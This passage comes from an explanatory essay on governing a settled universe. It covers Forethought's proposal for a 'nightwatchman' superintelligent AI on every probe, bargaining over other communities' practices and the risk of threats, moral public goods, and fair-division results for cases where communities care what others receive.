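Somebody also has to enforce the code. Nozick called his minimal state a nightwatchman, because it only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes something similar for a settled universe, with a superintelligent AI as the watchman.

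The proposal starts from what Forethought calls "galactic anarchy", in which settlers leave Earth with no common government. Even if attacking a galaxy is so hard that nobody needs to fear their neighbours, one rogue star system could do great harm in three ways. It could waste resources in a race to claim as much of the universe as possible. It could destroy everyone else, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. Forethought mentions one estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever do this deliberately. Finally, the rogue system could create far more suffering than today's factory farms, protected by the same defences that protect peaceful regions. Forethought treats the risks of wasteful races and mass suffering as nearly independent across star systems, so it considers both statistically inevitable if there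 are enough systems.

Punishing offenders afterwards would not work, because news travels too slowly between galaxies and no galaxy would want to pay for the response. Forethought cites the observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. So enforcement has to be local, and has to stop crimes before they happen:

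- Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman, except perhaps those too slow or simple to pose a threat.
- The nightwatchman stays strong enough to defeat anyone in the colony. To do this, it watches the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligent AIs.
- It stops new probes from leaving unless they carry a copy of it and obey the rules against racing.
- It audits how the colony uses its computers and other resources, and prevents whatever the code forbids.
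- It can enforce contracts between star systems if both parties ask, and might collect taxes for shared projects.
- It updates its rules when a legitimate authority tells it to, for example if everyone votes for a new prohibition.

The code would protect property and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or cause astronomical suffering. Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. In the table above, that means a risk per region of one in a trillion or less.

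Nobody can build such a system today. Forethought thinks that backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct might eventually make it possible. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

It also lists several costs. Settlers would lock in a set of rules, perhaps permanently. If the rules are too broad or too hard to change, they could stop moral progress, and we would not want any past government to have been able to fix its laws forever. If they are too narrow or too easy to change, a rogue region could evade or rewrite them. Forethought replies that a universe converted entirely to hedonium would lose all diversity, and one in which a wise AI made every important decision would have little freedom, so a nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that avoids catastrophe.

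If the nightwatchmen were all identical, they would also share any bug, which could put every colony at risk. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one is flawed, and a single failure might be enough to destroy everyone within reach. The right choice depends on the harm. For vacuum decay, it makes sense to use the single most reliable design, because one failure is as bad as many. For torture, anyone who thinks a billion tortured regions are a billion times worse than one has a reason to want several designs, so that one bug can't affect every galaxy.

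Finally, Forethought expects the nightwatchmen to monitor perhaps every large industrial facility in each star system, which would make the future less valuable to people who care a great deal about privacy or self-government. Forethought hopes the nightwatchmen won't need to monitor individuals, and suggests designing them to learn only whether somebody is breaking the code.

In a comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a reader proposed increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and watching what goes wrong before anybody leaves the solar system. This would catch common failures but would probably miss very rare ones. If a trial involved a million communities, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of an atrocity, the chance of seeing even one would be about 0.1%.

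### What the code would and would not catch

The code bans only *astronomical* suffering, which leaves out most of what people have in mind when they want no torture anywhere. A region running trillions of tormented minds on computers would need so much energy and hardware that an audit might easily find them. But a man can keep one slave in a locked room, and to stop him a nightwatchman would have to see inside every home in every region.

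The amount of surveillance needed depends on how small the forbidden act is. The first abolitionist would probably settle for monitoring industry, since that prevents most of the harm she cares about. Someone with zero tolerance for slavery would have to demand monitoring of homes as well. A ban on blasphemy would need even more surveillance, because the woman who prays alone in her house leaves no trace for an audit to find, so a nightwatchman would have to listen to her.

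The time limit raises a similar problem. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has separated the groups of galaxies. If most lives come after that point, as Ord expects, only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. Forethought acknowledges that this would not prevent a region from creating mass suffering. People who object on behalf of victims want to prevent exactly that, so they would want the nightwatchmen to stay on while most people are alive. They would then have to accept that most people who ever live would be watched by a machine whose rules nobody outside could correct, since updates could no longer arrive.

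### Prohibitions that are cheap to obey

A code works best when nearly everyone already agrees with it. Hardly any community now defends slavery, so the signatories would give up almost nothing by banning it. The ban would mainly guard against what their descendants might do.

People can also accept a prohibition they don't share if it barely restricts them. According to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre in the United States, the Navajo strongly oppose leaving human remains on the Moon, while NASA recently helped to arrange a lunar memorial. The Moon belongs to neither of them, so this sacred prohibition reaches beyond the territory of those who hold it. People who want their ashes sent into space have many other destinations, so the rest of humanity could easily respect the Navajo's wish. They could not respect it so easily if the Navajo objected to human remains anywhere beyond Earth.

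Vale and Mere both did better under a code that banned the practice each hated in the other, but only because those practices were a small part of each side's life. Suppose instead that Mere has only its bliss machines, which are worth 10 points to it, and loses 3 points from Vale's farms. Mere then scores 7 if both practices continue and 0 if a code bans both, so it won't sign.

Prohibitions that each affect few ways of life can together rule out most of them. Suppose each prohibition makes a random 2% of all ways of life illegal. Ten prohibitions would leave 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of ways of life legal, and a hundred would leave only 13%. If each of a hundred communities could forbid the one thing it most wanted to, most of them would have their own way of life outlawed.

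The bargainers therefore need a rule for adding prohibitions, and Forethought leaves open who should vote and how. If a majority could add them, the universe might end up with the laws Mill feared, which let the majority ban whatever disgusts it. If every region had to agree, a region that already tortured people could veto a ban on torture. A founding code that required unanimity at the start and a very large majority afterwards would avoid the worst of both problems, but would still give later majorities some power over private life.

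### When one side forbids what the other requires

No code can help if one community's ideal is exactly what another wants to prevent. Baum and Owe mention writers who want to spread life from Earth into space, and they have some sympathy for the argument that turning a desert into a forest is better than preserving the desert. Call those who want to spread life Seeders, and suppose a rival group, the Keepers, wants every lifeless planet outside the solar system to stay as it is.

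If both groups value each planet separately, they can split the planets evenly, and each gets half of what it wants. If the Keepers instead hold a zero-tolerance value, no split works, because seeding even one planet in a billion would leave them with nothing they want. A code that banned seeding would give the Keepers everything and the Seeders nothing, and a code that allowed it would do the reverse. The Seeders can't solve this by asking for less, so any compromise has to come from the Keepers.

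Sometimes the reason for a prohibition allows a compromise. Some people who want to prevent suffering also oppose spreading life, because most wild animals die young, often painfully. They need not object to a planet of forests, moss and microbes, as long as nothing on it can feel pain. The Seeders might agree to this if they care about living things in general, but not if they want animals such as elephants.

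A reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that some utopias are intolerable to each other. He imagined one person who sees the natural world as a hell-pit of suffering and another who thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI would be a kind of torture for everybody. He thought these two could not compromise.

The essayist replied that his argument concerned only the values people actually hold. People who see nature as a hell-pit, he said, usually care about total suffering and the very long term, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth and could leave Earth's wildlife alone in exchange for the rest. He had no such answer to people who demand that there be no suffering on Earth at all, but he thought this demand was rarer than disputes over sacred sites. On the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, for example, some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never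 rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

This is a good answer to a dispute about Earth. It shows that people can care intensely about suffering and still accept a division, as long as they add suffering up. But it works only if their opponents are content with Earth. A nature lover who wants wild forests full of animals in other galaxies is competing for the places that matter most to people who want to end wild suffering. The reader made a similar point in response, arguing that since both kinds of people exist, somebody will lose badly in any future.

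The claim that absolute demands are rare also needs evidence. It isn't unusual for people to say that no benefit could justify something, as firm opponents of kidney payments do, though many of them may object only to what their own country does. Nobody knows how many people would give up a good future for themselves to prevent a practice in a galaxy they will never see, so we can say only that they are probably a minority.

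In a population of 10 billion, even a demand made by one person in 10,000 would have a million supporters. Planners who only want to satisfy most people can go ahead without them. But they can't defend division on the ground that nobody has to lose, because these million people would lose.

New demands could also arise after the division. If an absolute demand that conflicts with everyone else's way of life has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking hold in any given region, it will take hold in about ten of 10 billion regions. An occasional atrocity is almost certain for the same reason. A nightwatchman could stop a community with such a demand from attacking its neighbours, but could not satisfy the demand.

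## Buying changes in other people's regions, and the danger of threats

Holders of a zero-tolerance value have little to bargain for, because they would offer nothing for partial compliance. People with milder objections can offer their neighbours something in return for a change. Economists call a harm that one party's choices impose on others an externality. When people have a nosy preference, we can treat the practice they object to as an externality, even though nothing physical crosses the border, and ask what they would have to offer to end it.

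### The price of a practice

Suppose A and B hold 50 regions each, and A follows a practice B dislikes, such as farming animals, in all of its regions. Each of A's regions is worth 1 to A with the practice and 0.9 without it. Each of B's regions is worth 1 to B, and each region where A follows the practice lowers B's score by 0.3. A therefore scores 50, and B scores 50 − 15 = 35.

B offers A *t* of its regions if A gives up the practice everywhere, including in the regions it receives. A would then hold 50 + *t* regions worth 0.9 each, for a total of more than 50 if *t* is above about 5.6. B would hold 50 − *t* regions and lose nothing to the practice, so it gains if *t* is under 15. If B transfers ten regions, A scores 54 and B scores 40.

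Suppose the two figures were reversed, so that the practice adds 0.3 to each region's value for A and subtracts only 0.1 for B. A would want more than 21 regions to give it up, and B would offer fewer than five. They can't make a deal, because the practice matters more to the people who follow it than to the people who object to it.

B has to compensate A because the division gives A full say over its own regions. If a treaty gave B a veto, A would offer fewer than five regions for permission to start the practice and B would want more than 11, so they would make no deal. The practice would not happen in either case, but B would score 50 with the veto and at most about 44 without it. People who think the practice is an atrocity will resent having to buy an end to it, and those with protected values may refuse to trade over it.

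An objector with few regions can still trade for some change. If B had only ten regions and A had 90, B would have too few to get the practice ended everywhere. But B could give A five regions in return for A ending the practice in 40 of its 90 and keeping it out of the new five. A would gain 4.5 and lose 4, while B would give up 5 and gain 12.

Governments and charities already make purchases like this. Pelc describes how the environmental charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, in return for protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Norway and other rich countries also support the Amazon Fund, which compensates Brazilian farmers for leaving the forest alone. Pelc expects such deals to narrow the gap between what the forest is worth to each side, though it should shrink even without them as incomes converge.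 Communities with equal shares of a rich universe would have smaller differences in wealth to trade on, so their trades would depend more on differences in their values.

### When many people object

Suppose that B is ten separate communities with five regions each, and that each loses 0.03 from every region where A follows the practice, or 1.5 in total. None would give up the 5.6 regions that A wants. If each gave up 0.6 of a region, A would get six and accept, and each objector would be 0.9 better off. But every objector benefits when the practice ends, even one that gave up nothing, so each would do even better if the other nine compensated A.

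One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if all ten communities sign. This may well work, since each knows that its refusal would wreck the deal. With a million communities, a single refusal would still wreck it, and nobody could tell whether a community that refused was holding out or didn't mind the practice. If the contract needed only 90% of them to sign, each could hope to be among the 10% that didn't.

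In its article on moral public goods, Forethought says it first expected superintelligent AI to make voluntary contracts of this kind easy, but came to think that free-riding is surprisingly hard to avoid. Advanced technology might even make free-riding easier, because people could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared goal and would then have no reason to contribute. Forethought did find one form of conditional contract that worked better in larger groups, because the gains from agreement grew faster than the difficulty of reaching it, but warns that other arrangements might not behave this way.

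A sale can fail even with a single buyer. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016) considers an owner tempted to cut down her tropical forest and a buyer who values the standing forest more than she values the timber. If she expects him to buy the forest, she will leave it alone. But while she leaves it alone, he gets what he wants for nothing and has no reason to pay, and if he never pays, she will cut. In an earlier version of the paper, Harstad shows that the two end up in a waiting game in which there is always some chance that she cuts the forest before he buys it. The more valuable conservation is, the less likely it is, and additional interested buyers make cutting more likely. If the owner sets the price and both sides are patient, she is certain to cut the forest.

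Harstad also compares buying the forest with renting it, and finds that renting does better when the owner is strongly tempted to cut it down and guarding it from afar would be expensive for the buyer. He thinks this explains why countries tend to buy conservation at home and rent it abroad. Protecting a region in A's galaxy would take B a lot of resources, which suggests that B should rent, paying A for its restraint over time. But B needs to be able to stop paying if A breaks the agreement, and if they are millions of light years apart, B would learn of the breach millions of years late.

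### Lying about how much one cares

Each side may also misstate its preferences to get a better price. Suppose A claims the practice adds 0.2 to each region, when the true figure is 0.1, and asks for more than 12.5 regions. B claims to lose 0.15 per region, when it would really lose 0.3, and offers no more than 7.5. The talks fail, although any price between 5.6 and 15 regions would have suited both.

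Communities have a reason to exaggerate their aversions when they bargain over borders, and to play them down if they later want to buy a change in another region. An arbiter could hold communities to what they said in the border talks, so that any that exaggerated would face higher prices later.

Pelc finds a similar temptation in trades between political opponents. In his model, a Democrat and a Republican each plan to give $100 to their own party, but agree to give it to a public park instead. The more committed the Republican is, the more he gives up, and the better the deal seems to the Democrat. So each would like to seem more committed than they are. Each would also like to break the agreement while the other keeps it.

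In a 2024 survey of 2,244 Americans, Pelc found that 86% would accept such a deal with a supporter of the other party, and 73% would accept one with an opponent on reproductive rights. People with stronger views were less willing, and their main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side. These were imaginary deals in which nobody had to change how they lived, so the results are better evidence of whether people find moral trade offensive than of whether they would sell a practice they valued.

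Daske (2018), in *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*, considers people who privately know both what an outcome is worth to them, leaving externalities aside, and how they judge the externalities. He asks which rules for choosing an outcome satisfy the Pareto principle, give people no reason to lie whatever the mix of people involved, and need no outside money. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, a rule can do all three only if it picks the outcome with the highest total of private payoffs, excluding externalities. Ending A's practice lowers that total, since A loses 5 and B's only gain, relief from something it dislikes, is an externality and isn't counted. So if Daske's assumptions hold, no rule that ends the practice can meet all three conditions, even though a sale could leave both communities better off.

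### Practices that exist to be sold

Ord also warns that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Even when the seller is honest, the buyer needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust. If Victoria gives to charity so that Paul will stay vegetarian, she has to trust that he would not have given up meat anyway. She can check what he eats, but not what he would have eaten without the deal, and Ord thinks contract law can't help here. The problem gets worse over time, because people can't say what they would otherwise be doing in ten years, let alone in ten million.

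Ord accepts that these incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed offers did harm. His argument is reassuring if a single buyer makes all the offers, but many buyers may go on paying even though they would all be better off if nobody did. Each gains from ending the practice it pays to stop, while the encouragement to start new practices harms all of them.

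A seller who starts a practice only to be paid to stop it is close to making a threat. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he thinks worthless. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas both parties to an honest trade can agree that it did not make the world worse.

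Suppose that the practice is worth nothing to A, and that A loses 0.02 for each region where it runs the practice. A announces that it will start the practice in all 50 of its regions unless B hands over ten regions. If B refuses and A goes ahead, B loses 15 and A loses 1. If B hands over the regions, it loses only 10, so it should do so if it believes A. But once B has refused, A has no reason to go ahead, so the threat works only if A can bind itself in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would remove much of the distrust that prevents honest trades, but such contracts could also make A's threat believable.

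B could make its own commitment never to pay, but then it couldn't pay A to give up practices that A sincerely values. To pay only for these, B would need to know whether A would follow a practice even if B didn't mind it, and A has a strong incentive to hide the answer.

A universal code enforced by a nightwatchman could rule out the cruellest threats by banning torture and mass suffering everywhere. It could not ban everything that upsets somebody, so A could still threaten B with something that only B finds unbearable. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that communities would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last. They also worry that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. They say they have not studied threats in depth,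 and that there is little public research because writing about threats may make them more likely.

### Which moral views do well out of trade

A small amount of deliberate harm can outweigh a lot of good on some moral views and hardly matter on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which views would come close to their ideal future through trade if people spent a small but meaningful share of all resources on carrying out threats.

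Much depends on whether a view is bounded above, meaning that no future, however large, can be worth more than some maximum, and on how the view combines goods and bads. Suppose a future contains 990 million units of good and 10 million units of bad, and no future can be worth more than 100. On a view that subtracts the bads from the goods, 980 million units of good remain, so the future is worth the full 100. On a view that scores goods and bads separately, with a limit of 100 on each, the two scores cancel and the future is worth nothing. If this second view has no limit on bads, the future is worth about −10 million. The future can also be terrible on a view that subtracts the bads, if each unit of bad counts as heavily as 1,000 units of good.

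| Kind of moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, subtracts bads from goods | Probably close to its ideal, unless bads weigh heavily | Close to its ideal |
| Bounded above, scores goods and bads separately | Far from its ideal, and perhaps worse than nothing | Close to its ideal |
| Unbounded, bads weigh about as much as goods | Uncertain, and unlikely to come close unless other views can share its resources | Still unlikely to come close |
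| Unbounded, bads weigh heavily | Far from its ideal | Still unlikely to come close |

Unbounded views do badly even without threats because they compete for the same resources. The exception is views that MacAskill and Moorhouse call resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Suppose one community cares only about bliss, another cares only about wisdom, and each has 50 regions. If each uses its regions only for its own goal, each scores 50. If they fill all 100 regions with people who are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each scores 90.

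The same idea can reduce the compensation needed to satisfy a nosy preference. If A could farm animals that felt no pain, losing only 0.02 in value per region, it would want little more than one region in compensation instead of 5.6.

Two communities can at most double their scores by sharing resources in this way. Forethought's article on moral public goods points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred value systems at once. That seems unlikely when the holders of each system have worked out exactly what they want, since the most efficient machine for producing bliss probably has no capacity to spare for wisdom. A minority with an unbounded view would then get roughly what its share of resources could buy.

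MacAskill and Moorhouse are uncertain which view is right, and draw two practical conclusions. The first is that preventing threats is very valuable, even if it takes a lot of resources, because most of the views they consider are vulnerable to threats. The second is that giving easily satisfied views the small share they need takes very few resources. They add that the timing of a bargain could matter. People who are not yet rich might settle for the things they can get enough of, but once they have those, they may want ever more of everything else.

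### Goods that everybody wants a little

Trade between people with unlimited wants can achieve much more if they also share a goal. In Forethought's example, the million galaxy owners all gained a thousandfold by agreeing to produce happy civilisations instead of simulations of themselves. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Ending A's practice was a moral public good for the ten objectors.

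If *N* people contribute equally to a shared good, each gets *N* times as much of it as she could fund alone. Agreeing is therefore better for each of them when *N* is larger than the factor by which she prefers her own project. The galaxy owners preferred their own simulations by a thousand to one, so if only 500 of them had shared the goal, they would have done better with their private projects.

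The example assumes that people value both goods in strict proportion to the amount, that nobody cares about anyone else's private projects, that everybody wants the same shared good, and that something makes them all contribute. In a second example, Forethought imagines 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them. They want basics such as food and shelter, where each extra dollar spent matters less than the last. They also want simulations of themselves, and a shared good that each person values one five-billionth as much as their own simulations.

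| | Basics | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | The rest | Nothing |
| Equal wealth, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Equal wealth, coordination | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

In the example, each person's implied score is 260 without coordination and 505 with it, but someone who spent all her money on herself while everybody else contributed would score 755. Forethought thinks the best-tested solution is a government that taxes people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. Social pressure can also work, though probably only in communities of a few hundred or a few thousand people.

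The article therefore argues for spreading power widely but against splitting the future into millions of independent regions that nobody can tax. A tax on every region would recover some of what a strict division loses, but it would also limit the full say each community was supposed to have. People who oppose it would be paying for other people's ideals.

The argument fails if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods regardless of price. Coordination makes these goods far cheaper, but such people would spend no more on them. Forethought points out that many people seem to behave this way today, since they rarely give more to charity after learning that some charities achieve far more than they had thought.

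It can also fail if people's private wants have a limit. Suppose each person wants only one unit of private projects and cares a little about a shared good. Someone who owned 100 units would spend one on herself and 99 on the shared good. A hundred people with one unit each would spend all 100 on themselves, even if they could coordinate, provided each valued her private unit more than 100 units of the shared good. In the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading wealth more widely sometimes did.

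Shared goals may not be worth funding either. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which many people might agree on. People may also prefer to coordinate in smaller groups. If a nationalist values a benefit to her nation a hundred times more than a benefit to everyone, she does better to cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. A group whose members hate the same things is also easier to extort, because one threat frightens them all. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off overall, but it could be bad for people who mainly want to prevent suffering.

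### Fair division when people care about other people's shares

Before communities can buy anything from each other, somebody has to decide who starts with what. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus posed the standard problem of fair division, how to share out a cake among people who like different parts of it, while he was in hiding during the Second World War. The usual theory assumes that people care only about their own slices. Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang (2013), in *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, drop that assumption, and let each person put a value on every piece of cake in every other person's hands. They define three standards of fairness:

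- A division among *n* people is proportional if each gets at least 1/*n* of the value of the division they would like best.
- It is swap envy-free if nobody would gain by exchanging slices with somebody else.
- It is swap stable if nobody would gain from an exchange between any two people, including two others.

Brânzei and colleagues prove that a swap-stable division of the whole cake always meets the other two standards. Such a division always exists if people's values vary smoothly across the cake, and it takes at most (*n* − 1)*n*² cuts, which is 900 for ten people. To prove that one exists, they divide the cake into *n* pieces so that everyone thinks it makes no difference which piece any given person gets, and therefore no exchange can help or hurt anyone.

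For galaxies, that method would give every community a similar mix of near and distant regions. It would be fair, but communities would miss out on the gains from trading nearby regions for distant ones.

An arbiter would also have trouble finding a fair division. Brânzei and colleagues prove that if he can ask people only how much they value a particular person having a particular stretch of cake, no finite number of questions can guarantee a proportional division, even between two people. A manageable number can still guarantee each of *n* people 1/*n*² of the value they place on their ideal division, or a quarter for two people. The difficulty disappears if he can ask people to describe their favourite way of sharing out a stretch and say what it is worth to them.

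The theory has an important gap because it allows only values of zero or more. Brânzei and colleagues warn that some of their results fail when people dislike what others have. For example, if A and B in the toy model with 100 regions have aversions of 3 and each gets half of the regions, neither would gain by exchanging halves, so the division is swap stable. But each scores −100, while a proportional division would give each at least 50, half the value of owning everything.

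*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (2018) criticises this standard of proportionality because it hardly responds to externalities. In the toy model, owning everything is worth 100 to A however much it dislikes B's way of life, so the standard always entitles A to 50. The paper proposes an alternative called average-share, which is what A could expect if an arbiter handed out the regions at random. A's average-share is 25 when its aversion is 0.5 and −100 when it is 3, and an even split gives it exactly that. This standard is more realistic, but a community can receive its fair share by this measure and still prefer an empty universe.

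If the arbiter can't split galaxies, some envy may be unavoidable. Economists usually tolerate envy that would vanish if we left one item out of the comparison. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, allow people to like or dislike what others receive, and prove that a division between two people can always meet this standard. They also consider a stricter standard, which requires the envy to vanish whichever item we leave out, as long as leaving it out reduces the envy. With three people, sometimes no division meets it. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities*, prove that deciding whether such a division exists for three people is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every large case.

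Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* that leaving out one item is not always enough for larger groups. The number we may have to leave out grows with the square root of the number of people, so it doubles when four times as many take part. For 10,000 communities it would be some multiple of 100, which is very few out of 20 billion galaxies. The paper also describes a method that sorts the items into bundles that everybody considers nearly equal and hands the bundles out at random, so nobody can expect to gain by lying about how much they mind what others get. This method gives a weaker guarantee, since the number of items we may have to leave out grows in proportion to the number of people.

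Such standards can conflict with deals that communities later want to make. When B gave A ten regions to end its practice, both gained. But A then had 60 regions and B had 40, so B would have been better off swapping territories with A, even if A resumed the practice in the 40 regions it received. An arbiter who required the division to stay envy-free would have to forbid the deal. It makes more sense to apply such a standard once, when drawing the borders, and then let the communities trade.
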